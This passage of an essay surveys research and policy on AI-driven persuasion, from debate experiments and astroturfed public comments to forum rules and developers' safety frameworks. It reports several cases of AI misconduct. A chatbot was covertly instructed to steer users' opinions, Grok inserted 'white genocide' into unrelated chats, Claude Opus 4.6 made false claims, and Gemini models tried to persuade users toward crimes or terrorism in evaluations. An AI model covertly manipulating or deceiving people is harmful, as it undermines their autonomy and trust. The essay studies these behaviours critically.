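It is less clear that people learn anything they can use elsewhere. After a debate, Carro and colleagues asked some judges a different question on the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but a change that size could easily be chance.

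Both experiments tested factual questions, where one side was right, rather than questions like whether a city should ban cars. They also guaranteed that everyone heard both sides. A campaign won't include its rival's bot in its chats with voters, and the two campaigns may reach different people. Their effects could then cancel out in the vote count even though every voter they reached had heard only one side.

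### Rich campaigns, small groups and AI companies

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that whoever can get and deploy the best systems could gain power, probably those who already have the most money. AI beat professionals as well as amateurs, so a rich campaign could use it to replace its paid persuaders.

Rich campaigns could pull further ahead even if everyone had the same AI. Suppose one campaign can afford 10,000 conversations and another 1,000, and each gains 5 supporters per 100 conversations. The richer campaign gains 450 more supporters than the poorer one. If AI doubles both campaigns' success rates, the gap grows to 900.

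The strongest argument that AI helps small groups is that many of them had no skilled advocate before. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) offers a mathematical reason why advocates have been so expensive. It proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. Adopting a persuasive message that someone else has found is easy, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. This is why a lawyer can persuade people using only facts that were already public. AI can't overcome this difficulty in the hardest cases, but it can often find a good enough argument cheaply. By comparison, a 14-minute conversation with a human canvasser costs about £33 at the £140 an hour canvassers earned in the experiments.

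The best test of this hope so far is discouraging. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The tool launched in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks earlier than in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues used this gap in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) to compare how petitions changed in countries with and without the tool. They estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had it.

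Raters judged petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive, but those petitions did no better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though the drop could be due to chance. The number of people writing petitions didn't rise, and among people whose first petition had failed, those with the tool did no better on their second attempt than those without it.

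Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may put less effort into promoting a petition they didn't really write, though they couldn't test this. The tool used a 2023 model and couldn't talk to readers, so a modern chatbot might help a small charity more. Still, the result suggests that many small groups need an audience more than better arguments.

The companies that supply AI could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to it, because they decide what their models will argue for. If the leading models argued well for closing the city centre but refused to argue against it, the Yes campaign would get 56 in the payoff table and the No campaign 40. GPT-5.2's resistance to promoting conspiracy theories suggests that a developer can make a model refuse reliably.

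A supplier could also try to persuade users directly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed, so a supplier that wanted to influence users would have to be more subtle.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an experiment with 3,160 American voters, who first used the researchers' own chatbot service for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a random group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36.

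The hidden persuader rarely had a chance to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of users still never saw the topic mentioned. If those users didn't change their views, the others' views shifted by an average of about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6). That is still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, probably because the chatbot mostly made its case in passing.

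Hidden steering worked better when people had a reason to discuss the subject. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid users to talk about social media. A chatbot secretly instructed to be positive about it moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. A supplier would therefore have the most influence over questions users already ask, such as whom to vote for.

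No way of distributing this power is obviously safe. Clark argues in *Import AI 462* that leaving it to the market would make advertising far more effective, while reserving it for governments could help authoritarian ones stay in power. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the suppliers.

### What a careful letter used to show

A long, careful letter to a councillor used to be evidence that its writer cared, because it took an evening to write. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) calls this a mental proof, meaning an action that gives others good reason to believe a claim about what is in the person's mind.

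Suppose writing the letter takes £20 worth of someone's time. Getting the councillor's attention is worth £50 to a resident who cares about the closure and £5 to one who hardly does. Only the first resident writes, so the councillor can tell them apart. If a chatbot cuts the cost to £10, the letter still shows that the writer cares. If it cuts the cost to £1, both residents write, and the councillor learns little from either letter.

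Effort also matters in private arguments. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when AI had done much of the writing. Using AI only to fix spelling or grammar made no difference.

Job applications provide the best evidence that making writing easy destroys this kind of signal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where programmers send a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the programmer spent on it.

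Before AI writing tools became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. This was a large advantage, since most bids were between $30 and $250. Employers were right to care about tailoring, because programmers who sent tailored proposals had put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job. Once the tools were common, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether a programmer would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

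Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by simulating a market in which written proposals reveal nothing about ability. The most able fifth of programmers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on that assumption, whereas the change in employers' behaviour comes from real hiring decisions. A similar loss occurred on Change.org. Before the AI tool, petitions that raters found persuasive tended to do better, but afterwards the link weakened or reversed.

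Public officials face the same problem when they try to judge how much people care about a proposal. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality agency considered charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 opposing this one through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The board rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, quotes CiviClick's chief executive as saying the company had contacted more than half a million people.

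The agency's staff asked a small sample of the supposed writers whether they had sent the comments. Five replied, and three knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false. State lawmakers asked for an investigation in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

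It is also unclear how much AI mattered. Nobody has established how CiviClick used it, and sending messages in other people's names doesn't require AI. People inside the agency thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and the consultant behind the campaign said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. With AI, though, 20,000 letters no longer have to look alike. Officials could once discount identical form letters, but CiviClick advertises AI help with writing custom ones.

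### Whether arguments become more alike

AI may make public argument as a whole less varied, even though it can word each petition differently. Corpus and colleagues measured this by converting each petition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how similar each pair of lists was, on a scale from −1 to 1. Access to the tool raised average similarity from 0.24 by about 0.06, or 23%.

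The typical petition also became about 50% longer, and harder to read. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the most frequent. Everyone on Change.org used the same tool with the same hidden instructions, so writers who choose between several chatbots might produce more variety.

Competition between campaigns may not restore variety to public debate. The weak effect of personalisation suggests that mostly the same arguments work on everyone. If so, rival campaigns that test their messages have good reason to settle on the same few arguments for each side. Voters might then hear the best-known arguments more often and be less likely to hear an unusual one that happens to be right.

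### Choosing how divided the public is

Cheap persuasion could also affect how evenly opinion divides. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. It defines polarisation as ½ − |*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of people who support a policy. Polarisation is therefore zero when everyone agrees and highest when opinion splits evenly, regardless of how hostile the two sides are to each other.

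Suppose a government may want to raise or cut taxes, depending on the economy, and that moving public opinion by *x* percentage points costs £10,000 × *x*², so large shifts are disproportionately expensive. If 80% of people favour higher taxes, winning a majority for a tax cut requires a 30-point shift, which costs £9 million. If only 55% favour them, it requires a 5-point shift, which costs £250,000.

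A divided public is therefore useful to a government that may change its mind. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in the model, if it shifts public opinion at all, always shifts it towards an even split. The cheaper persuasion becomes, the faster the elite does this.

Competition can reverse this. Suppose two parties with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is a danger to the party in office, because its rival can easily win them over later. A rival that values getting its way at £4 million will pay to move opinion by up to 20 points (20²/100 = 4), so the party in office can protect its policy by raising support to 70%.

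If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the rival can afford to move opinion by 40 points, so support is safe only if it is at least 90%. If the cost falls to a tenth, the rival can afford to move opinion by 63 points, and even unanimous support isn't safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, broad agreement can last between elections when persuasion is expensive, but opinion moves towards an even split when persuasion is very cheap.

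The model assumes that opinion stays where the last government moved it. Because AI's effects mostly fade within months, a real government would have to keep paying for persuasion. Only the party in power can influence opinion in the model, so it describes a state that dominates the media better than an election in which both campaigns have bots. Opinion also ends up nearly evenly split in the referendum example, but through a different process, since neither campaign wants that result.

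Other work predicts a different kind of division. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) warned that if many groups used advanced persuasion tools, people could split into communities that hardly talk to one another. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) presents a model in which AI summaries give readers a more balanced picture, but publishers competing with those summaries may make their own content more polarised.

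One experiment gives some reason for hope. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people who first talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them changed their position more in a later discussion with other people. But they trusted that chatbot less and thought the conversation was worse, so most people would probably choose a chatbot that agreed with them.

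### Invented crowds

AI could also change what people think others believe. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, warns of large groups of AI personas that coordinate, join online communities and create the appearance of a consensus. The article is a forecast and doesn't measure whether such swarms change anyone's mind.

The mechanism is plausible, though. *Artificial Influence* points out that people are already bad at estimating how common a view is and tend to conform to those around them. Suppose 200 residents discuss the city centre in an online group, and 120 of them support the closure. If a campaign adds 100 personas who oppose it, support appears to fall from 60% to 40%, although no resident has changed their mind. Some supporters may then stop speaking up, and a councillor who reads the group may conclude that the closure is unpopular.

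A swarm could therefore succeed without making a single good argument, so experiments on how well AI argues may reveal little about how dangerous swarms are. A better test would add AI personas to some discussion groups and not others, then measure both members' own views and what they think their neighbours believe. Researchers could tell volunteers that some members may be artificial, but those volunteers would probably be more suspicious than people in an ordinary local group.

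## Restraint by people who use AI in arguments

A campaign that fills a residents' group with invented people is cheating, whatever it argues for. Most people who use AI to argue do something more ordinary, such as drafting a letter to a landlord or a reply to a stranger, and what they owe the other person is less obvious. Someone who holds back may also lose to an opponent who doesn't. Even so, there are good reasons for several norms for individual users, and some forums now enforce versions of them.

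### Seven norms

**People who use AI in an argument should say when it wrote their words.** The other person then knows that a confident tone may not be the sender's, and can ask which parts the sender stands behind. Hiding the use of AI also makes people suspicious of everyone else. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, according to Retraction Watch.

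Disclosure puts honest writers at a disadvantage, because many readers skip anything with an AI label. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, tried compulsory disclosure in May 2026. Tremlett and Francis (2026) report in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that some people disclosed when they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had substantially edited it. In July the forum dropped the requirement, and it now uses software to label posts.

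**One norm is to assert only what you understand and could defend unaided.** Pigweed's *AI usage*, a software project's rules for contributors, allows them to use AI but requires them to understand their work and "be able to constructively argue about it". But people rightly say many things they couldn't defend alone, such as that their blood pressure tablets work, so the norm is reasonable only if citing a source they have good reason to trust counts as a defence. Citing a chatbot rarely counts, because the person citing it usually told it which side to take.

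**Checking the facts.** If each claim in an AI-written letter has a 90% chance of being accurate, independently of the others, a letter with 20 claims has a 12% chance of containing no errors (0.9²⁰), while a letter with five has a 59% chance. But checking uses up the time that AI was supposed to save. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, used to ask for at least a minute's work on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, according to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. AI's replies to the elite debaters averaged 294 words, which would take about six minutes at that rate. Six minutes is reasonable for a letter to a landlord, but few people would spend that long on a quarrel with a stranger.

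**People who use AI in arguments should send no more than the other person can answer.** AI has made long messages quicker to write but no quicker to answer. The elite debaters needed about 95 seconds for each short reply, so answering 37 claims separately would take them nearly an hour. If the other person gives up halfway, an audience may think they have lost. But some questions are complicated, and a length limit favours whoever has the simpler case. A sender can mostly avoid both problems by giving the two or three most important reasons and offering the rest on request.

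**People who use AI in arguments should not invent a speaker.** An invented career gives readers false evidence, even on a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where everyone uses a pseudonym. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report objected that the pseudonyms mean only the words should matter, but a pseudonym only hides a name. A council employee who criticises the council under a pen name, for example, deceives nobody about what she has seen.

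It helps to ask the AI for the best case against one's own position, because chatbots tend to flatter people about their quarrels, and people can be persuaded by one-sided messages they help write. However, someone who reads the opposing case only to prepare rebuttals can end up harder to persuade without being any better informed. Writing down beforehand what evidence would change one's mind helps prevent this.

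**It's better not to use AI where the other side expects only you.** *A Theory of Argumentative Norms* (Stoltz, 2022) proposes that people's expectations of an argument depend on whether its goal is persuasion, inquiry, identity or play. In experiments that weren't about AI, people judged arguments that broke these expectations to be worse and less pleasant. A woman who asks her husband why he forgot her birthday wants to know what he thinks, and perhaps whether he will make the effort to tell her. A chatbot's answer gives her neither his thoughts nor his effort, even if it is well written.

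This norm is hard on people who freeze in a quarrel or whose partner always out-talks them. They could use AI beforehand to work out what they want to say, then say it themselves.

### Answering for what you say

The norm about defending what you send rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Someone who argues with another person in their own name implies that they will answer for what they say.
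2. Someone who sends text they can't defend can't answer for it, so they create a false impression.
3. The other person relies on that impression when deciding what to believe and how much effort to put into a reply.
4. Misleading people about something they rely on wrongs them.

It follows that sending text you can't defend wrongs the person who receives it.

The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the fullest case for this view. Most of what people tell one another is hard to check, so listeners keep track of who has been reliable. That works only if speakers risk some reputation on their claims and accept follow-up questions. If someone takes credit for claims that turn out to be true but blames the chatbot for false ones, their record becomes useless to listeners.

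How much a speaker implies depends on the setting. A student in a debating contest argues for whichever side she is assigned, and nobody takes her speech as a statement of her beliefs. But she has to answer the other team, so she still implies that she can defend the argument.

A more practical challenge to the second premise comes from a Hacker News discussion that began with a comment by the site's moderator, dang. One user suggested that readers could paste an AI-written document into a chatbot and ask the chatbot about it, getting answers in seconds when an author might take days. This works for questions about traffic or housing law, but if the reader wants to know why the sender ignored an obvious alternative, the chatbot can only guess. Another user, who reviews AI-written documents at work, said that when one contains a mistake, a reviewer can't tell whether the author misunderstood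 the subject or just failed to notice the AI's error, and so doesn't know what to explain.

A critic could also reject the third premise and say that a sound argument is sound whoever sends it. That is right when the reader can check every step, as with a computer-checked proof forwarded by someone who knows no mathematics. In most everyday disputes, the reader can't. A councillor who reads that shops will lose customers probably hasn't seen the surveys, and has to decide how far to trust the writer. The more a reader has to take on trust, the more it matters that the writer can answer for it.

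By the same reasoning, a man who repeats a newspaper column he doesn't understand also wrongs the person he is arguing with. That seems correct, though the wrong is usually minor. AI makes this kind of bluffing much easier, but the argument gives no reason to object to a tenant who learns her case from a chatbot and then defends it herself. It also doesn't apply to someone who writes "a chatbot suggested this and I haven't checked it", which may annoy the recipient but doesn't mislead them.

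### Speechwriters, lawyers and weaker parties

On this account, a minister who reads out a speechwriter's words does nothing wrong, because everyone knows that ministers have speechwriters and the minister has to take questions afterwards. Dawn Drescher, commenting on the EA Forum's policy, compares AI to the junior researchers who write up a busy senior colleague's ideas, and sees no reason to treat it more strictly. The argument from answerability gives no reason to do so either, if the ideas are the sender's own and the sender has checked the text.

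Nick Laing, another commenter, wants to hear people's own words because he values contact between people, and says the quality of the ideas is only half of what matters to him. Valuing contact explains the norm about partners better than answerability does. Even if a husband could defend every sentence of an AI-written message to his wife, she could reasonably feel that he hadn't talked to her.

Requiring people to defend an argument "unaided" can be too strict, as the example of lawyers shows. People hire a lawyer because they can't defend their own case. The court knows that the lawyer may not believe in the case, but the lawyer has to answer the judge's questions and can lose the right to practise for lying. So it may be enough that somebody is accountable for the argument. A chatbot can answer questions, but it has no licence to lose, so the person who uses it remains responsible.

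Suppose a nurse from Poland understands the plan to close the city centre to cars but writes English slowly. She could defend her view in Polish, so she can answer for it, and the norm should apply to her reasons, not her wording. But she has to check that the AI hasn't changed her meaning. LessWrong's moderators warn that AI editing often adds qualifications and changes words in ways the writer wouldn't endorse but can easily miss. Strict rules can shut such people out altogether. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that a Reddit forum for open-source software barred AI projects and added rules that exclude people who don't speak English.

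The hardest case is someone facing a much better-resourced opponent. A tenant may need a legal argument that she couldn't defend against her landlord's solicitor. If she leaves it out, she may lose a dispute she ought to win, while the solicitor gives up nothing. But she can use the argument and be honest about how much she knows. She could write, "I understand that you have to repair the boiler within a reasonable time. If you disagree, please tell me why." The solicitor then has to answer the argument. She can also write at greater length than she would to a relative, because the solicitor is paid to read it. Her weaker position doesn't excuse citing an invented regulation, which the solicitor would probably catch anyway.

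### What forums forbid

*AI Rules?* (2024) found that early rules about AI on Reddit were more often about images than about other AI content, and that the concerns they expressed were most often about quality and authenticity. Several newer rules are about conversation. Hacker News has had this guideline since 11 March 2026, according to AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026): "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans."

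Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the English edition's norms but isn't binding policy, gives a similar reason, which is that editors settle disputes by discussing them, and comments that don't express a real person's thoughts don't help. The German edition went further in February 2026, when its editors voted 208 to 108 for a broad ban, as The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports. Some opponents thought such a big change should need a two-thirds majority, and the proposal got 65.8%. Search Engine Journal quotes the r/ChangeMyView moderators' description of their rule as it stood in April 2025.

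| Forum | What it forbids | What it allows | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia discussion pages | AI-generated comments | Help with grammar and unfamiliar words | Editors may strike out or collapse obvious cases, and repeated misuse may lead to a block |
| German Wikipedia | Text that AI wrote or edited, including in discussions | Spelling and grammar fixes, checked translations | Permanent blocks for repeat offenders, but none in cases of doubt |
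| Hacker News | AI-generated and AI-edited comments | No stated exceptions | Moderators' judgement |
| LessWrong | AI text in posts outside labelled blocks | Light AI editing, research with AI | Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector |
| r/ChangeMyView | Undisclosed AI content and bots | The rule covers only undisclosed use | Moderators, and Reddit's own filters |

Wikipedia and Hacker News both want to be fair to people who write in a second language, but Wikipedia lets them use AI to check their grammar, while Hacker News bans AI editing, partly to protect them. The Hacker News moderator dang, who says the rule needs to be applied with care, explains that other users often attack comments that sound like AI, so people who run their English through ChatGPT get punished for trying to improve it. One user replied that moderators notice only the AI editing that shows,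 and that successful corrections are probably far more common. That is a good objection, because a ban based on the visible failures could stop many harmless uses.

LessWrong's rule comes closest to the argument from answerability. Its moderators ask what happens if a reader wants to know why an author is so confident of a claim, and the author has to admit that the AI wrote that sentence. But a detector measures whether text looks AI-written, not whether its author could answer for it. Someone who rewords a chatbot's reasoning without understanding it can pass, while someone who could defend every word of an AI-written post gets rejected unless they put it in a labelled block.

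The AI researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that the policy, as written, seemed to cover several of his own widely read posts. He dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it up and edits the result. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had given them a score of zero. When Nanda suggested letting authors vouch for their text instead, a moderator said that people, including experienced users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they stood behind what they had posted.

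### Evasion and false accusations

Nobody knows how many people obey these rules, because those who break them undetected aren't counted. The Zurich accounts are a rare exception, since the researchers eventually revealed them. The forum's users never raised the alarm. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's automatic spam filters hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, which left 13.

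People also accuse one another wrongly. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that Wikipedia's policy on articles says human writing can resemble AI's. In the Hacker News discussion about AI-written documents, the user who reviews them at work answered a critic, then decided that the critic's comment was "clearly ai-written" and regretted replying. The critic denied it, neither could prove anything, and they stopped discussing the original point.

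As a rule against AI-written comments succeeds, a larger share of accusations are false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written comments and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI writes 200 of every 1,000 comments, the detector flags 180 of them and 8 human ones, so about 4% of its accusations are false. If the rule reduces AI-written comments to 10 in 1,000, the detector flags 9 of them and about 10 human ones, so more than half of its accusations are false.

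Tremlett and Francis call the EA Forum's AI detector "remarkably accurate" but give no error rate. To avoid labeling human writing as AI, the forum sets thresholds that let some AI writing go unlabeled, and authors can dispute a label with the moderators. German Wikipedia's rule against blocking anyone in cases of doubt has a similar purpose. Both policies let more rule-breakers through, which is sensible where a mistake could drive away an honest member.

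### A resident prepares for a council meeting

Suppose a resident drives her disabled father to a clinic in the city centre and opposes closing it to cars. The council will vote on Thursday after a meeting at which each speaker gets three minutes. She could use AI well or badly at every stage:

| Step | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Making up her mind | Asking for the best case on each side | Asking only why the closure would be a disaster |
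| Checking | Opening the study that the AI cites on shops in another city | Quoting its figure because it sounds damning |
| Writing the speech | Having AI cut her notes to three minutes, then deleting anything she couldn't explain | Reading out a legal argument she doesn't understand |
| Rehearsing | Having AI play a hostile councillor | Having AI search a councillor's posts for something that will make him lose his temper |
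| Writing to the council | Sending one page under her own name, with a note that AI helped to draft it | Sending 90 questions the night before the vote, or letters from invented neighbours |
| Taking questions | Answering from her notes, or saying she doesn't know | Secretly reading out answers that AI sends to her phone |
| Making peace with a neighbour | Asking AI why he might support the closure, then going to see him | Sending him an AI-written message as her own |

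Checking may mean she has to give up an argument. Suppose the study found that shops lost 12% of their trade in the first three months and recovered it within a year. "Trade fell by 12%" would be true, but she now knows it would mislead the councillors. She should mention the recovery as well or leave the figure out, even if a speaker on the other side wouldn't do the same.

The resident should probably answer a councillor's questions without a chatbot on her phone. He usually wants to know what she has seen and what she thinks, and a chatbot can't tell him that. It's a close call, because the council's officers may have consultants beside them passing notes, and it seems unfair to make her answer alone. If he asks for facts such as traffic figures, she can say openly that she would like to look them up, or offer to reply in writing. Live captions or translation would also be fine, since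 the answers would still be hers.

She can handle the legal argument much as the tenant did. If the AI suggests that the council should have assessed how the closure would affect disabled people, she can ask at the meeting whether the council was required to do so and whether it did. The council's lawyer can then answer, and she doesn't have to present herself as a legal expert.

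## Restraint by developers and governments

The resident who prepares honestly for the council meeting chooses to, but a campaign that invents neighbours won't. The companies that train AI systems can restrain such a campaign without its consent, and governments can restrain both the campaign and the companies.

A developer makes four separate decisions about persuasion: whether to train a model to persuade, what to measure before release, what the model may argue for, and which uses to ban and try to detect. It can be strict about one and lax about another.

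### Whether to train for persuasion

The simplest restraint is for developers not to reward a model for changing people's minds. Such rewards make even a model small enough to run on a laptop more persuasive.

The largest developers say they want their chatbots to respect users' judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own, even by leaving out relevant facts. In *Claude's Constitution*, which guides Anthropic's training of Claude, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, including evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant.

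A developer can make a model more persuasive without trying to. If people rate convincing answers higher, training a model to earn high ratings also trains it to convince. OpenAI's post-training made one version of GPT-4o clearly more persuasive than an earlier one, whether or not that was the aim. Developers therefore have to measure persuasiveness even if they never reward it directly.

### What to measure before release

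OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the most serious AI risks. Its first Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

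Persuasion clearly meets some of these criteria. Researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of people, and harm from it is plausible. Severe harm is harder to demonstrate, because so few people reply to persuasive bots. AI persuasion is new in that, unlike earlier propaganda, it can outperform experts and talk to thousands of people at once. Whether it meets the last criterion is debatable. Most of AI's effect on opinion fades within months, but an election result stands even if voters later change their minds.

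Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a model with a high level of a tracked capability until it has put sufficient safeguards in place. Because of the change, persuasiveness no longer triggers that requirement, however high it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best things about the original framework, and complained that OpenAI hadn't even kept it as a subject for research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

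Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 as a Critical Capability Level, a point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The category remained after an April 2026 revision (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*), although Google DeepMind (2026) still calls it exploratory.

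Whether today's models have reached that level depends mostly on what counts as high stakes. An AI that shifts people's opinions by 14 points on British policy questions is changing beliefs systematically, and arguably substantially. But those people were paid participants rating their opinions on a screen, which may not count as a high-stakes setting.

In Google DeepMind's tests, researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a condition with no AI, one where an AI explicitly steers them, or one where it does so less explicitly. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again and observe what people do. They assess both how well a model manipulates people (efficacy) and how often it tries to (propensity).

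When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, it found more attempts at manipulation than with earlier models, but no evidence that they worked better. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, point out that the test had too little data to show whether they did. On one measure, the odds that a person's opinion flipped were more than twice as high as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

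Suppose, for example, that an old model flips the opinions of 10% of people, and a new one doubles the odds, which raises the share to about 18%. With 100 people in each group, the confidence interval for the increase runs from about −1 to 18 percentage points. That includes zero, so the test can't rule out that the new model is no worse. With 400 in each group, the interval runs from about 3 to 13. If a company releases a model whenever a test finds no significant harm, it can therefore pass by running a small test. It would be better to decide beforehand how large an increase would be unacceptable, then recruit enough people to detect it.

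### What a model may argue for

OpenAI lets its models argue for nearly any side. Examples of acceptable answers in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec include a speech for an election candidate, an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, and a defence of taxes for a user who dislikes them.

OpenAI forbids political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups. The model should refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use young people's money worries to stir up anti-government feeling. The rule applies even when a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate. The model can discuss the subjects he cares about and give him general arguments, but it shouldn't tailor them to him. Otherwise anyone could get a tailored argument by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

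This rule probably does little to make political persuasion weaker. In the experiments on British politics, personalisation increased persuasion far less than an instruction to use facts and evidence did, and the rule still allows a general speech full of facts. The better reason for the rule is that exploiting a neighbour's insecurities wrongs him, even if a general letter would have persuaded him just as well.

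OpenAI has since announced a new version of the Model Spec, built around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's approach to persuasion has probably not changed much.

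The two companies differ more in how they protect the people their models talk to. Under the October 2025 edition, OpenAI's models shouldn't, by default, mislead anyone, including third parties, but a business that builds on them can override this with explicit instructions. The business can also have a chatbot argue against affirmative action without telling users that the business chose the position. OpenAI relies on its usage policies to deal with businesses that abuse this freedom.

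Anthropic gives businesses less freedom. They can give Claude another name and personality, but they can't have it deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their own interests with tricks such as false urgency. A voter who texts with a campaign's bot counts as a user, so these protections cover her even though the campaign pays for the bot.

The woman whose brother sends her AI-written messages gets less protection. Askell and Carlsmith apply their honesty rules only to Claude's own sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a one-sided essay on request. Whether it should help the brother depends on how much harm the message might do. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

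There is good reason for this difference, since the brother is responsible for what he sends and Claude can't check what he tells it about their mother. But it means the strictest rules protect people who can ask whether they are talking to an AI, rather than his sister, who doesn't know to ask.

Askell and Carlsmith also suggest a version of the disclosure test. It is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person would be upset to find out. They acknowledge that training is imperfect and Claude may not behave as they intend. In the conspiracy experiments, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 made many false claims to people who hadn't agreed to be deceived.

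### Persuading people to do terrible things

A developer's rules have little effect if its models don't follow them. The research organisation FAR.AI has tested whether models will try to persuade people of things that almost everyone would condemn. Its 2025 paper *It's the Thought that Counts* introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which researchers tell a model to persuade a user of a claim, give it a statement of the user's view and check whether it tries. The claims range from "cake is better than pie" to calls to join a terrorist group. The test measures only willingness to persuade, because it would be unethical to test the most harmful arguments on real people.

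The first results, in August 2025, showed that leading models almost always refused to help a user commit a crime, but many would try to persuade someone else to commit it. Even the model that did this least often tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

Kowal and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026:

| Model | Attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | Near zero |
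| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), for comparison | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), high reasoning setting | About 25% |

The results for GPT and Claude show that developers can almost eliminate this behaviour, but Google evidently hadn't. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that FAR.AI told Google about the first results and that Google quickly began working on a fix for future models. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than its predecessor at the low reasoning setting, which makes the model think less before it answers.

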